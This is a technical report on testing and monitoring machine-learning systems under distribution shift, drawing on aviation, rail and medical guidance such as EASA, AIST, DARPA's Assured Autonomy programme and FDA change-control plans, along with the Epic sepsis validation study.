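Developers test robustness by altering an input slightly, for instance with noise or blur, and checking whether the model still gives the right answer. EASA uses "robustness" for adverse inputs and "stability" for ordinary ones, while international standards tend to call both robustness.

Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible alterations to an input. A FashionMNIST picture has 784 pixels. If each pixel can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ versions, or about 10³⁷⁴. Formal verification can cover all of them in a single proof.

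AIST's *Technical Report on Machine Learning Quality Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) measures robustness by the maximum safe radius. For a model *f* and an input *x*, this is the largest δ such that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ δ

where ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Exact calculation is expensive. AIST found that Reluplex, a solver from 2017, could handle a few hundred neurons at most, while a 2019 method managed more than 100,000. Other methods calculate a smaller radius that is certainly safe, and one of them was about 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

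Randomised smoothing works on still larger networks. The system adds random noise to its calculation, repeats it tens or hundreds of times, and combines the answers. This gives a safe radius that holds with a stated probability. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the system less accurate.

These tools have improved, but they were still hard to scale when EASA studied them with Collins Aerospace, an avionics company. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) called for more research before developers could use formal methods on models with many inputs. A year later, Galibert and colleagues reported that most of the properties developers could verify were still local, meaning they held only near particular inputs.

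Collision avoidance is a partial exception because developers have tables of right answers, which don't exist for photographs of signals. The ACAS Xu network takes a few numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed. Developers can check the network against every entry in the tables, which leaves only the values between entries unchecked. Because there are so few inputs, they can sometimes prove properties of the whole range. In a method called reachability analysis, they calculate every position the aircraft could reach after each successive piece of advice and check whether any is too close to another aircraft.

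A safe radius is limited evidence for a camera, even near the images the developers have, because the formula compares the model's answers with each other and not with the correct answers. A model that misreads a red signal as green can have a large safe radius around its mistake, so developers have to check the original answer separately. They can report the share of test images that the model reads correctly and with a radius of at least δ, but this share is also an average over a sample, so Hoeffding's inequality and the total variation distance still apply.

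A proof about a small region also doesn't cover a new kind of input. Fog changes nearly every pixel by many shades, so a foggy picture is far outside a region that allows changes of one shade. Developers can't enlarge the region until it includes fog, because the amount that pixels change is a poor measure of whether a picture still means the same thing. At 500 metres, the signal lamp in the earlier example is only two pixels wide, and a moderate change to those few pixels could turn red into yellow. A region that allowed changes that large would include pictures for which the model *should* give different answers.

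NASA researchers have tried regions other than a sphere around one image. Brat describes a tool called Prophecy, which infers a condition under which a network seems always to behave in a certain way, then tries to prove that it does. The condition may cover more inputs than a sphere would, but developers still need to know that a new image meets it.

Zhao (2020) accepts local robustness as evidence for low-level claims about a network, but not as enough on its own to show that the whole system is safe. That seems right for the cab camera. A proof that slight sensor noise won't change its answer could support one branch of a safety case, but the branch on fog would still need tests on pictures of fog.

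### Models with the same score

Two models can do equally well on a test and still behave very differently when conditions change. Researchers have called this underspecification since around 2020, because the training data and the test don't specify which model the developers should get.

Suppose every signal in the cab camera's data has three lamps, with red always at the bottom. One model learns to recognise the colour of the lit lamp, and another learns its position. Colour and position always agree in the data, so both models score 98%. The operator then installs the camera on a line where each signal has a single lamp that changes colour. The first model may still work. The second gives the same answer every time because the light is always in the same place, so it is right a third of the time if the three colours are equally common.

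More test images from the original line would never distinguish these models. If one image in 1,000 came from a single-lamp signal, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of them. The second model would get six or seven of those wrong, lowering its overall score by less than 0.1 percentage points. Somebody comparing total scores would probably put the difference down to chance, though they would notice the errors at once if they looked at those ten images separately.

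Developers can look for underspecification by training several copies of a model from different random starting values and comparing their outputs on images from a new line. When the copies disagree, at least one is wrong, so developers can find errors without labels, as in the DeepXplore experiments. The comparison will miss errors that all the copies share, as they might if they all learned to rely on position.

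The choice of bound also matters less when a model is underspecified. The colour model and the position model have the same test score, and P and Q are the same for both, so any guarantee based only on those quantities has to allow for the worse of the two. For a stronger guarantee, developers need a test in which colour and position indicate different answers.

### Testing at increasing distances from the training data

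Brat's main criticism of EASA's draft was that its suggested methods for guaranteeing generalisation assumed that training, test and operational data came from one distribution. He thought this assumption was probably fair for a program that predicts how fast aircraft climb and descend, because airlines have records of many similar flights. He did not think it was fair for recognising runways, or for NASA's own study of an aircraft that identifies its path from images. Assuming identical distributions in those cases would make developers far too confident.

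NASA instead built a series of test sets that were progressively less like the training data, and measured where performance dropped. For the cab camera, the developers might test new journeys on the same line, then another line with the same kind of signals, and then a line with different signals and weather. If accuracy went from 98% to 97% and then to 70%, they would have evidence for using the camera on similar lines and a good reason to keep it off the last one. Unlike a total variation bound, this result depends on how the model behaves. It could also reveal that a model had learned the position of the lamp.

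Testing a model on data further and further from its training data gives developers a measured limit on how far the inputs can move before performance becomes unacceptable. This is weaker than a guarantee, because the developers choose the test sets and decide what counts as "further away". A model can work in a different country and still fail in low sun on its home railway line. To apply the limit on a moving train, the system has to estimate how far the current image is from the training data before anyone knows whether its answer is right.

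## How should a deployed system detect and handle unfamiliar inputs?

A system that can detect when an image is too unlike its training data also needs a safe way to keep operating without the learned component. Engineers call the part that checks for such problems while the system runs a runtime monitor, and the safe alternative a fallback.

### What the guidelines ask for

In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA expects applicants to build systems that check that their inputs are inside the ODD and that their outputs are within the performance limits the developers specified. The system also has to give its outputs a confidence level and detect when that level is too low. An output check on the cab camera might reject a signal that seems to change from red to green and back within a tenth of a second.

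The input check has to cover the distribution of each ODD parameter as well as its range. The system can check ranges on every frame, because a single image can show that the train is in fog when the ODD excludes fog. Detecting a change in distribution, such as a rise in night journeys from 40% to 70% of the total, requires a batch of data and may come too late for some of the journeys in it.

EASA also wants the system's monitoring results recorded for three groups. The operator uses the records to oversee daily safety, the developer to look for drift, and investigators to reconstruct an accident. Recording must start automatically, before or when the system does. At 30 frames a second and one megabyte per image, the cab camera would produce 108 gigabytes an hour. The operator might delete most images after a day but keep those from just before and during each deviation, which EASA considers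 the important part of the sequence.

AIST bases the amount of monitoring on the level of quality the system needs. At the lowest level, developers decide before release how they would respond if a change in the environment made the system noticeably worse. At the middle level, they compare the system's answers with what happened in operation, as far as the use allows. At the top level, they must have quality monitoring that also protects privacy. The third edition gives its least specific advice for the most dangerous systems, because it leaves open what AIST should add for its three highest safety levels.

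AMLAS ends with integrating the component, so the whole system's safety case has to cover what happens when the component gives a wrong answer.

### How a detector recognises an unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution detection automatically recognizes inputs unlike the training data while a system is operating. A detector calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

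The cheapest score comes from the model's own confidence:

*s*(*x*) = 1 − max P(*y* | *x*), over all answers *y*

where P is now the probability that the model assigns. If the cab camera gives red 70%, yellow 20% and green 10%, the score is 0.3. But the three probabilities have to add up to 100% even if the image shows a cow, because the model has no fourth answer available. The model that learned the position of the lit lamp could answer "red" with 99% confidence at every single-lamp signal. Developers can calibrate a model so that its answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but they do this with test data, and the match may not survive a shift.

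Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training data. Cima and colleagues point out that a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, which is too many for most statistical methods. Developers can reduce it to a few features, such as average brightness, contrast and the amount of texture. If *z* is the list of features for an image, μ their average in the training data and Σ a table of how they vary together, the Mahalanobis distance *d* is given by

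*d*² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

Suppose brightness and contrast usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.8. An image two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of about 2.1. The distance rises to about 6.3 for an image with brightness two standard deviations above average and contrast two below. Fog often makes images bright and low in contrast, so this detector could detect fog even though neither value is very unusual alone.

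Reducing images to features also loses information. A change in the features means the images have changed, but images can also change without changing the features. For example, a single-lamp signal on a clear day can have ordinary brightness and contrast. Cima and colleagues also warn about programs that correct images before the model receives them. Brightening a dark image brings its brightness into the normal range without restoring the lost detail, so developers need to track how much correction the program applied.

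An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from those numbers. Developers train it on familiar images, so a badly rebuilt image suggests the input is unfamiliar. It may detect differences that nobody thought to list, but its learned features are harder to interpret than a feature like brightness.

A deployed system can score how unfamiliar an input is by measuring disagreement between several models, which developers can also use to find errors before release. Different models are likely to behave differently on unfamiliar data. If three out of five classify a signal as red and two classify it as yellow, the score might be 0.4. However, running five models takes about five times as much computing power as running one.

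### How developers score a detector

A detector can miss an unfamiliar input or raise a false alarm on a familiar one, and changing the threshold exchanges one error for the other. Researchers often summarise its performance at all thresholds with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals

AUROC = P( *s*(unfamiliar input) > *s*(familiar input) )

for one randomly chosen input of each kind. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

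An AUROC of 0.95 sounds good, but it can correspond to a detector that few operators would want. The table assumes that the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width:

| False alarms on familiar images | Unfamiliar images detected |
|---|---|
| 25% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 8% |

An operator who can accept false alarms on only one image in 10,000 would miss 92% of the unfamiliar images. The detection rate at a false alarm rate the operator can accept is therefore more useful than the AUROC.

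Both figures also depend on which unfamiliar images the developers chose. Almost any detector can separate railway signals from pictures of clothing, but a signal with low sun behind it is much harder to flag as unfamiliar. Tuning the detector makes the figures depend even more on that choice. For example, a threshold tuned on fog to catch low-contrast images may miss glare, which can raise the contrast.

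A fairer test uses kinds of shift that the detector wasn't tuned on. Developers could tune it on fog and snow, then score it on glare, dirty lenses and single-lamp signals. They should report each kind separately, because detection rates of 99%, 98%, 97% and 6% average 75%, even though the detector almost never catches one of the conditions. Even then, they can't estimate a detection rate for conditions nobody foresaw, because Hoeffding's inequality requires a random sample from the distribution in question, and no one can randomly sample unforeseen conditions.

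### More than a thousand false alarms an hour

The cab camera takes 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector raises

0.01 × 108,000 = 1,080 false alarms an hour

If a detector in a car checks 30 inputs a second and raises a false alarm on 1% of them, it will raise one about every three seconds, and a driver would switch it off or learn to ignore it. Developers usually combine evidence over time instead of acting on every alarm. If the system responds only to three alarms in a row, and false alarms are independent, the chance of three false ones is one in a million, which works out to about one false response every nine hours.

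Neighbouring frames are rarely independent. Cima and colleagues distinguish between errors caused by an isolated quirk, which may vanish when a single pixel changes, and errors in a region of the input space with little training data, which are likely to continue into the next frame. The same distinction applies to false alarms. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame and the overall rate stays at 1%, the 1,080 alarms an hour come in about 108 runs, averaging ten frames each.

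| Alarms in a row before the system responds | Time taken | False responses if frames are independent | False responses if 90% continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | One in 9 hours | 87 an hour |
| 30 | 1 second | Practically none | 5 an hour |
| 60 | 2 seconds | Practically none | One in 5 hours |

Waiting two seconds reduces false responses to a tolerable number, but a train at 160 km/h travels 89 metres in that time. The rule also delays or misses real alarms. If the detector has a 90% chance of catching each foggy frame, independently of the others, the chance of it catching 60 in a row is less than 0.2%, and each missed frame restarts the count. A rule such as "45 of the last 60 frames" would usually trigger a response to fog after about 50 frames, but it would produce more false responses than requiring all 60.

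The developers can only estimate these rates from continuous recordings. A test set of separate photographs doesn't show how long false alarms last.

### What happens after an alarm

For the cab camera, the simplest fallback is to hand the job back to the driver. At 160 km/h, a driver who needs five seconds to look up and find the signal travels 222 metres in that time, so the system has to alert the driver early enough to respond. AIST also suggests using ordinary software to keep the model's outputs within a normal range, returning to an earlier version of the model, or suspending operation.

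ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes a design in which a monitor can switch from a complex function to a simpler recovery function. If the monitor, the switch and the recovery function are all trustworthy, the complex function can be less so. The design is much like the one for runtime assurance in the Department of Defense guidebook. Some engineers have hoped that a good monitor and fallback would make it unnecessary to show that the learned component itself is safe, but according to Cima and colleagues, EASA did not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

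There are several objections to relying on a monitor that switches the system to a safe recovery function when it detects danger. A safe recovery function may not exist. A taxiing aircraft can brake to a halt, for example, but it may be in more danger standing on a runway than moving. Recognising danger can also be as hard as the original task. To detect every signal that a camera system misreads, a monitor would have to read signals better than the camera system does, and the developers might as well build that ability into the camera system. The switching mechanism can also fail. Even a perfect monitor only catches failures and doesn't make them rarer, so a camera system could be safe but still useless if it had to hand back control every few minutes.

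The benefit also depends on whether the monitor fails in the same conditions as the camera. If the camera misreads 2% of signals and the monitor catches 90% of those errors, 0.2% of signals are misread without being caught. But suppose the developers measured the 90% in fog, and both the camera and the monitor do worse in glare. If the monitor catches only half of the camera's errors in glare, at least 1% of signals are misread without being caught, and multiplying the two average failure rates would badly underestimate the danger.

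Cima and colleagues conclude that monitoring and fallback controls are not a general substitute for guarantees on the component, and that developers should assure the network and its out-of-distribution detector together, to a high level. This seems right for a camera that reads signals. The argument is weaker where a simple, independent measurement, such as an aircraft's position on the ground, can reveal the failure.

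### A monitored aircraft on the taxiway

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has tried this second kind of case. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a synopsis from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a programme that aimed for "continual assurance". Developers provisionally justify confidence in a system when they design it, then keep monitoring and re-evaluating it as the system and its environment change.

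DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports on the first phase, after 18 months of research. Universities and companies developed the tools, and teams led by Boeing, Northrop Grumman and a US Army vehicle centre evaluated them on aircraft, underwater vehicles and land vehicles. The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on an aircraft that taxies by itself.

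In the taxiing system, a neural network finds the centreline of the runway in camera images. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* presents it as a demonstration of an architecture for components that current methods can't certify. As Cima and colleagues describe the design, the monitor can stop the aircraft in any of these situations:

- GPS and inertial navigation show that it has gone too far outside its safety margins.
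- An ordinary computer vision program, which also looks for the centreline, disagrees significantly with the network.
- An autoencoder finds that the images are unlike the training data.

GPS is the most independent check, because mud on the lens can't affect it. The vision program uses different rules from the network but may depend on the same view. The developers did not treat the autoencoder as a trusted component or rely on it to enforce safety. The demonstration is therefore better evidence for checking a network against other sensors than for out-of-distribution detection, which Cima and colleagues would make much more central.

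The teams tested their tools in a simulator and on a small aircraft. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal has videos of Collins Aerospace's demonstration, in which engineers simulated a defect in the learned component and the monitoring system intervened to keep the aircraft safe. During the live exercise, the system detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the testers added noise to the camera feed or obscured it, the system stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

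DARPA gave no detection or false alarm rates for these tests. The tests show that a monitor and a fallback can work together on a real aircraft, but not how often they would fail or how they would handle an anomaly the testers hadn't prepared. The programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said that important work remained before real-world use, including better coverage of hazards and more robustness to changes in the environment.

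HRL Laboratories used a monitor on the land vehicle for a different purpose, to measure how far the real vehicle departed from mathematical models of its learned components. HRL's researchers had proved safety properties for those models. The monitor addresses a common weakness of such proofs, which apply to the real system only while it behaves as the model assumes.

### Detecting drift in batches

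Drift is distribution shift that develops over time after release. No single image needs to look odd, so testers compare a recent batch with the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the methods that AIST mentions, does this for a single feature such as brightness. It uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max |*F*₁(*v*) − *F*₂(*v*)|, over all values *v*

where *F*₁(*v*) is the share of training images with a brightness of at most *v*, and *F*₂(*v*) is the same share for recent images. If 30% of the training images and 45% of the recent ones are darker than some value, *D* is at least 0.15. With 1,000 independent images in each batch, a gap above about 0.061 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so this is clear evidence of drift.

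With 100,000 images in each batch, the limit falls to about 0.006, and the test will detect changes that hardly matter. If the share of daytime images at the level crossing rose from 40% to 41%, a statistical test on batches of that size would almost certainly detect the change, and the operator would investigate it even though accuracy had risen by only 0.18 percentage points. Testing many features also causes false alarms. If the operator tests 20 independent features every day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm each day is 64%.

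Tests on the inputs also can't detect concept shift, such as the one caused by the new rule on maintenance trolleys. AIST therefore lists the input data, the model's outputs, its accuracy, and indicators of whether the product is serving its purpose, such as benefit to users, as things to monitor in operation. Only accuracy directly measures whether the model's answers are still right, and measuring it requires correct answers to compare them with.

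Correct labels may arrive late or never. For the cab camera, the operator could compare each reading with the signalling centre's log a day later. At the level crossing, nobody records every moment when the track was clear, so people would have to label a sample of images by hand. They should choose the sample at random, because images that set off an alarm are probably harder than average.

Even with a regular supply of labels, an operator may be slow to detect a rise in errors. Suppose the operator checks 1,000 random images a month from a camera that normally misreads 2%. The operator expects 20 errors, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, and investigates if there are 34 or more, just over three standard deviations above average. If the true error rate rises to 3%, the chance of reaching 34 in any one month is about one in four, so the operator would take about four months on average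 to notice that errors had increased by half. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more needless investigations.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that these difficulties are widespread. The report, written for CAISI, draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants had trouble detecting drift, setting a baseline to measure it against, and obtaining reliable labels, and they lacked trusted guidelines for choosing monitoring methods.

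Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, its infrastructure, its interaction with people, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. They focus on generative AI but consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning. The report collects problems and opinions without testing solutions, so it would give a railway operator little help in choosing a drift test.

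### When to test again

One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. AIST and EASA partly address this by asking developers to decide in advance how they will respond to changes.

AIST wants developers to estimate before release how often they will update the model, or what would make an update necessary, and to decide how they will judge whether a new version is acceptable. At AIST's middle level, developers repeat the original tests before each update. At the top level, they also use regularly refreshed test sets and data from operation. If a model keeps learning while in use, the system itself has to check quality and suspend an update that makes the model unacceptably worse.

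An update that lowers the overall error rate may still be unacceptable. Suppose the old cab camera misreads 2,000 of 100,000 test images and the new version misreads 1,500, but 300 of those are images the old version read correctly. If many of the 300 show distant red signals, the operator could reasonably refuse the update. AIST recommends deciding how to handle such cases before anyone has a new version they want to release.

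EASA sets out which parts of learning assurance developers must repeat after different kinds of change. If they move an approved model to a new location, they must collect, label and verify data for that location and verify the model again. If they change only the onboard computer, they can keep the data but must check the model's performance on the new hardware. The monitoring objectives apply again in both cases, since a threshold that suits one location or computer may not suit another.

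For a new location, EASA tells developers to focus on changes in the limits of the ODD and does not expect new parameters. The single-lamp signals show how that expectation could be wrong. If every signal on the original line had three lamps, the developers may never have listed signal type as a parameter. They would need to check the new line for unlisted differences before deciding which tests to repeat.

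## How does medical guidance deal with new hospitals, patients and updates?

Almost every hospital that installs a medical AI program differs from the places where the developers collected their data. It may have different scanners, older patients, or a higher or lower rate of the disease. Hospitals often find out later which patients were ill, so researchers can check the program's answers after it is in use. Medicine therefore has more field evidence on such differences, known as distribution shift, than most industries.

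### The same program in two clinics

Suppose a program looks for a disease in scans. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the patients who have the disease. Its specificity is 95%, meaning it correctly clears 95% of those who don't. A specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have the disease, and a screening programme, where 2% do, both install it. For every 1,000 patients they can expect these results:

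| | Specialist clinic | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| True alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 40 | 49 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 82% | 27% |

If π is the share of patients with the disease, the last row comes from

true share = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

This is label shift, as with the obstruction detector at the level crossing. A doctor who learned to trust the alarms in the clinic would be wrong about most of them in the screening programme. The program's negative results, however, become more reliable. In the clinic, 20 of the 780 patients it clears are ill, compared with 2 of 933 in the screening programme. To keep 82% of alarms true when the illness is less common, the developers would have to raise specificity to about 99.6%.

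The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which may be too optimistic. Patients at a specialist clinic often have advanced disease, which is easier to see. If sensitivity fell to 70% in the screening programme, there would be 14 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only 22% of alarms would be true. The hospital can use the formula to correct for a known disease frequency, but it needs local test results to detect a fall in sensitivity.

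### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known disappointing local test was of a model that used patient records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic, a US company whose software holds patient records for many hospitals. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital. They compared its scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

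The model had an AUROC of 0.63, so a patient who developed sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than one who didn't. Epic had given hospitals figures between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues examined, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct.

The low frequency of sepsis explains some of the false alarms but not most of the problem. With the measured sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83%, only about a third of alerts would be true even if 20% of patients had sepsis. The results may differ from Epic's figures partly because doctors use several definitions of sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Moving the alert threshold wouldn't raise the AUROC, although retraining on local records might.

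This result comes from one hospital system and an early version of the model, which Epic later revised. But it is strong evidence that a hospital can't rely on a supplier's figure without checking it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not reviewed the model before hospitals began using it.

### What the regulators' principles ask for

In October 2021, a few months after the sepsis study, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published 10 guiding principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). Each is only a paragraph long, and several concern distribution shift.

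The regulators want clinical studies, training data and test data to include enough patients with the relevant characteristics, such as age, sex and ethnicity, for the results to generalise reasonably to the intended patients. They also want testing under clinically relevant conditions, including the clinical environment, important subgroups of patients and the way doctors work with the program. Makers should be able to monitor a model in real use. If they retrain it, they should control the risk that it becomes biased or gets worse.

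The principle on independent test data is the most specific. Developers have to consider every source of dependence between training and test sets, including patients, hospitals and the way staff acquired the data. Suppose each patient in a collection has five scans, and the developers put each scan at random into the training set (80%) or the test set (20%). The chance that a patient with a scan in the test set also has at least one of the other four in the training set is

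1 − 0.2⁴ ≈ 99.8%

so the test would consist almost entirely of patients the model has already seen. The developers can avoid this by assigning whole patients to one set or the other. That still leaves the hospital in common. If its staff use a portable X-ray machine for the sickest patients, a model could do well in the test by recognising the machine, then fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

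The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), to which the three countries' regulators belong, issued its own version in January 2025. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, called it practically identical to the 2021 principles. That is fair overall, but some of the additions matter for a new hospital. In *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), IMDRF adds geographical location, medical condition and the environment of use to what data should represent. It also extends this principle to the data that makers use for monitoring, and asks them to identify groups of patients for whom the model may do worse over time.

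IMDRF also added that the extent of external validation should be "proportionate to risk". External validation means testing a model on data from outside the places where its developers trained it, as Wong and colleagues did. Under this principle, the maker of a high-risk device could hardly justify testing at only one hospital, but IMDRF doesn't say how many would be enough. The maker of a low-risk device could use the same principle to justify very little external testing.

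Regulators wrote both sets of principles, and industry and academia could comment. ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineering, commented on the international draft in August 2024. Its *IMDRF (Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled) WG Comment Form* (2024) recommended building on the work of the three regulators. IMDRF did so, but probably would have without the recommendation, since little of the text changed.

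Neither document is detailed enough for a tester to follow step by step. IMDRF presents its principles as a "call to action" to standards bodies and regulators, who are supposed to work out the methods. It has since begun this work itself in a draft from April 2026, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. One appendix links the principles to steps in a device's life, and others cover common evaluation metrics and labelling.

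### What the Coalition for Health AI adds

The regulators' principles are mainly for device makers. Hospitals have to choose among finished products, including some that no regulator has reviewed. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings the buyers and sellers together. Its members include hospitals and universities such as the Mayo Clinic, Duke and Stanford, and companies such as Microsoft and Google. They wrote its *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare* (2023), while federal agencies, including FDA, took part as observers. This nearly reversed the sectors' roles in the regulators' documents.

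CHAI's model card is a short standard form on which a developer describes a product's intended use, training data, performance and known risks. A hospital buying the disease detector could use the card to check whether the developers had tested it on patients being screened or only in specialist clinics. In joint guidance published in September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, asked hospitals to assess risks and bias in the tools they use and to keep monitoring quality after installation.

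The developer fills in the model card, so a hospital still needs some evidence of its own. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points, a hospital needs around 100 patients who have the disease. If 2% of patients have it, that means about 5,000 scans with confirmed diagnoses. A large screening programme might collect these in weeks, but a small rural hospital could need years, by which time the developer may have changed the software. Hospitals with similar patients and equipment could pool their results, but they might overlook a problem that only one of them has.

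### Approving updates in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has to make a new submission to FDA for any change after release that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can be such a change, and a maker might want to retrain several times a year. If each update needs its own review, the maker may leave an old model in use even though the patients it is used on have changed.

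With a predetermined change control plan, FDA reviews future changes together with the original device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. If the maker then carries out a change exactly as the authorised plan describes, it needs no new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan include:

- a description of each planned modification and the performance it should achieve
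- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the modifications, with acceptance criteria set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks

Suppose a program detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and its maker wants to retrain it once a year. The plan could require at least 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity at each of four hospitals that supplied no training data. FDA says test data should generally come from several sites other than those used for training. If the new version has 93% sensitivity overall but only 85% at one hospital, it fails, and the maker can't release it under the plan. The maker also couldn't drop that hospital and retest, because FDA would regard this as a deviation from the plan, which would probably require a new submission.

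The main advantage is that the maker has to commit to the test before seeing the result. This prevents the manipulation that was possible at the level crossing, where a supplier could pick a favourable mix of day and night images. But a plan also needs good acceptance criteria. If it lets each version's sensitivity be one percentage point lower than the last, to allow for chance, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% after 10 updates without a failed test. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the original version, would prevent this.

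FDA has a similar safeguard for new products. Makers get permission to sell many devices by showing that each is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the maker must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

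### What a plan can't cover

FDA recommends that plans contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. These may include retraining on new data of the same kind or accepting images from another make of scanner. A maker can sometimes add a claim about a subgroup of patients once it has enough data on them. A change can't alter the device's intended use, so a maker couldn't turn the collapsed-lung program into a cancer detector under its plan.

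Some devices adapt to each hospital. If 200 hospitals each have their own version, an average result no longer describes any particular version. FDA asks makers to state which local conditions would justify a local change and whether people or software will carry out the updates. It will consider automatic updates, but acknowledges that they are more complex and suggests that makers limit how far the software can change the model.

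A plan is much less useful for changes nobody expected. Suppose hospitals adopt a new treatment that alters how healing lungs look on an X-ray. If a maker had planned to retrain on similar data, its protocol may no longer test the right thing, and the maker will need to discuss a new plan with FDA. A drift monitor might detect the problem, but the old plan doesn't authorise a fix the maker devises afterwards.

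FDA also doesn't intend to re-examine whether changes made under a plan were adequate when the maker submits a later version. The maker documents each change in its own quality system. FDA recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. A hospital could learn from this summary what test an update was supposed to pass, but not necessarily how well the update performed.

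FDA wrote this guidance in consultation with other groups. It published a discussion paper with 18 questions in 2019, held workshops, and asked a committee of patients for recommendations. It then published the draft in April 2023 and the final guidance in December 2024. The August edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, but the law is, so an authorised plan affects what a maker may do.

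### FDA guidance on the rest of a device's life

FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft. Its 67 pages cover development, risk management, data and the documents that makers should submit (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Two large trade associations told FDA that the draft partly repeated existing guidance (McCarty, 2025, *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*).

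For fiscal 2026, FDA put the final version of the guidance on its B-list, which is for documents it would publish if resources allowed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 FDA moved the guidance to its top priorities for the next 12 months. A maker preparing a submission in late 2026 can read what FDA was thinking in January 2025, but can't be sure which parts the final version will keep.

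| Subject | Latest FDA document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Planned updates | Guidance on change control plans | Final, August 2025 |
| Software that supports clinical decisions | Guidance on which functions count as devices | Final, January 2026 |
| AI-enabled devices throughout their life | Guidance on development and submissions | Draft, January 2025; a priority for fiscal 2027 |
| Generative AI devices | Discussion paper | Published August 2026; comments closed in October |

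The discussion paper is the furthest from being a rule. FDA (2026) announced it on 18 August to collect views on risk assessment, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. One of its ideas is to assess a generative device somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess a doctor. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a maker would first test the device on benchmarks of clinical knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm that it works in real or realistic clinical conditions. The second step could be a randomised trial or something cheaper, such as shadow deployment, in which the device typically processes current cases without influencing care.

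FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Patients could get useful devices sooner, but they would bear more of the risk while the maker collected evidence. Monitoring is also weakest where the correct diagnosis becomes known late. In an interview cited in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the director of FDA's digital health centre said the agency ultimately wants to issue formal guidance on generative AI.

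### Has testing changed since the guidance?

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020, before the 2021 principles. The summaries for 93 of them (72%) reported no test at more than one site. All but four of the 130 devices had only retrospective tests, which use records or images collected in the past. None of the 54 devices that the researchers rated high-risk had a reported prospective study, which is planned first and then follows new patients.

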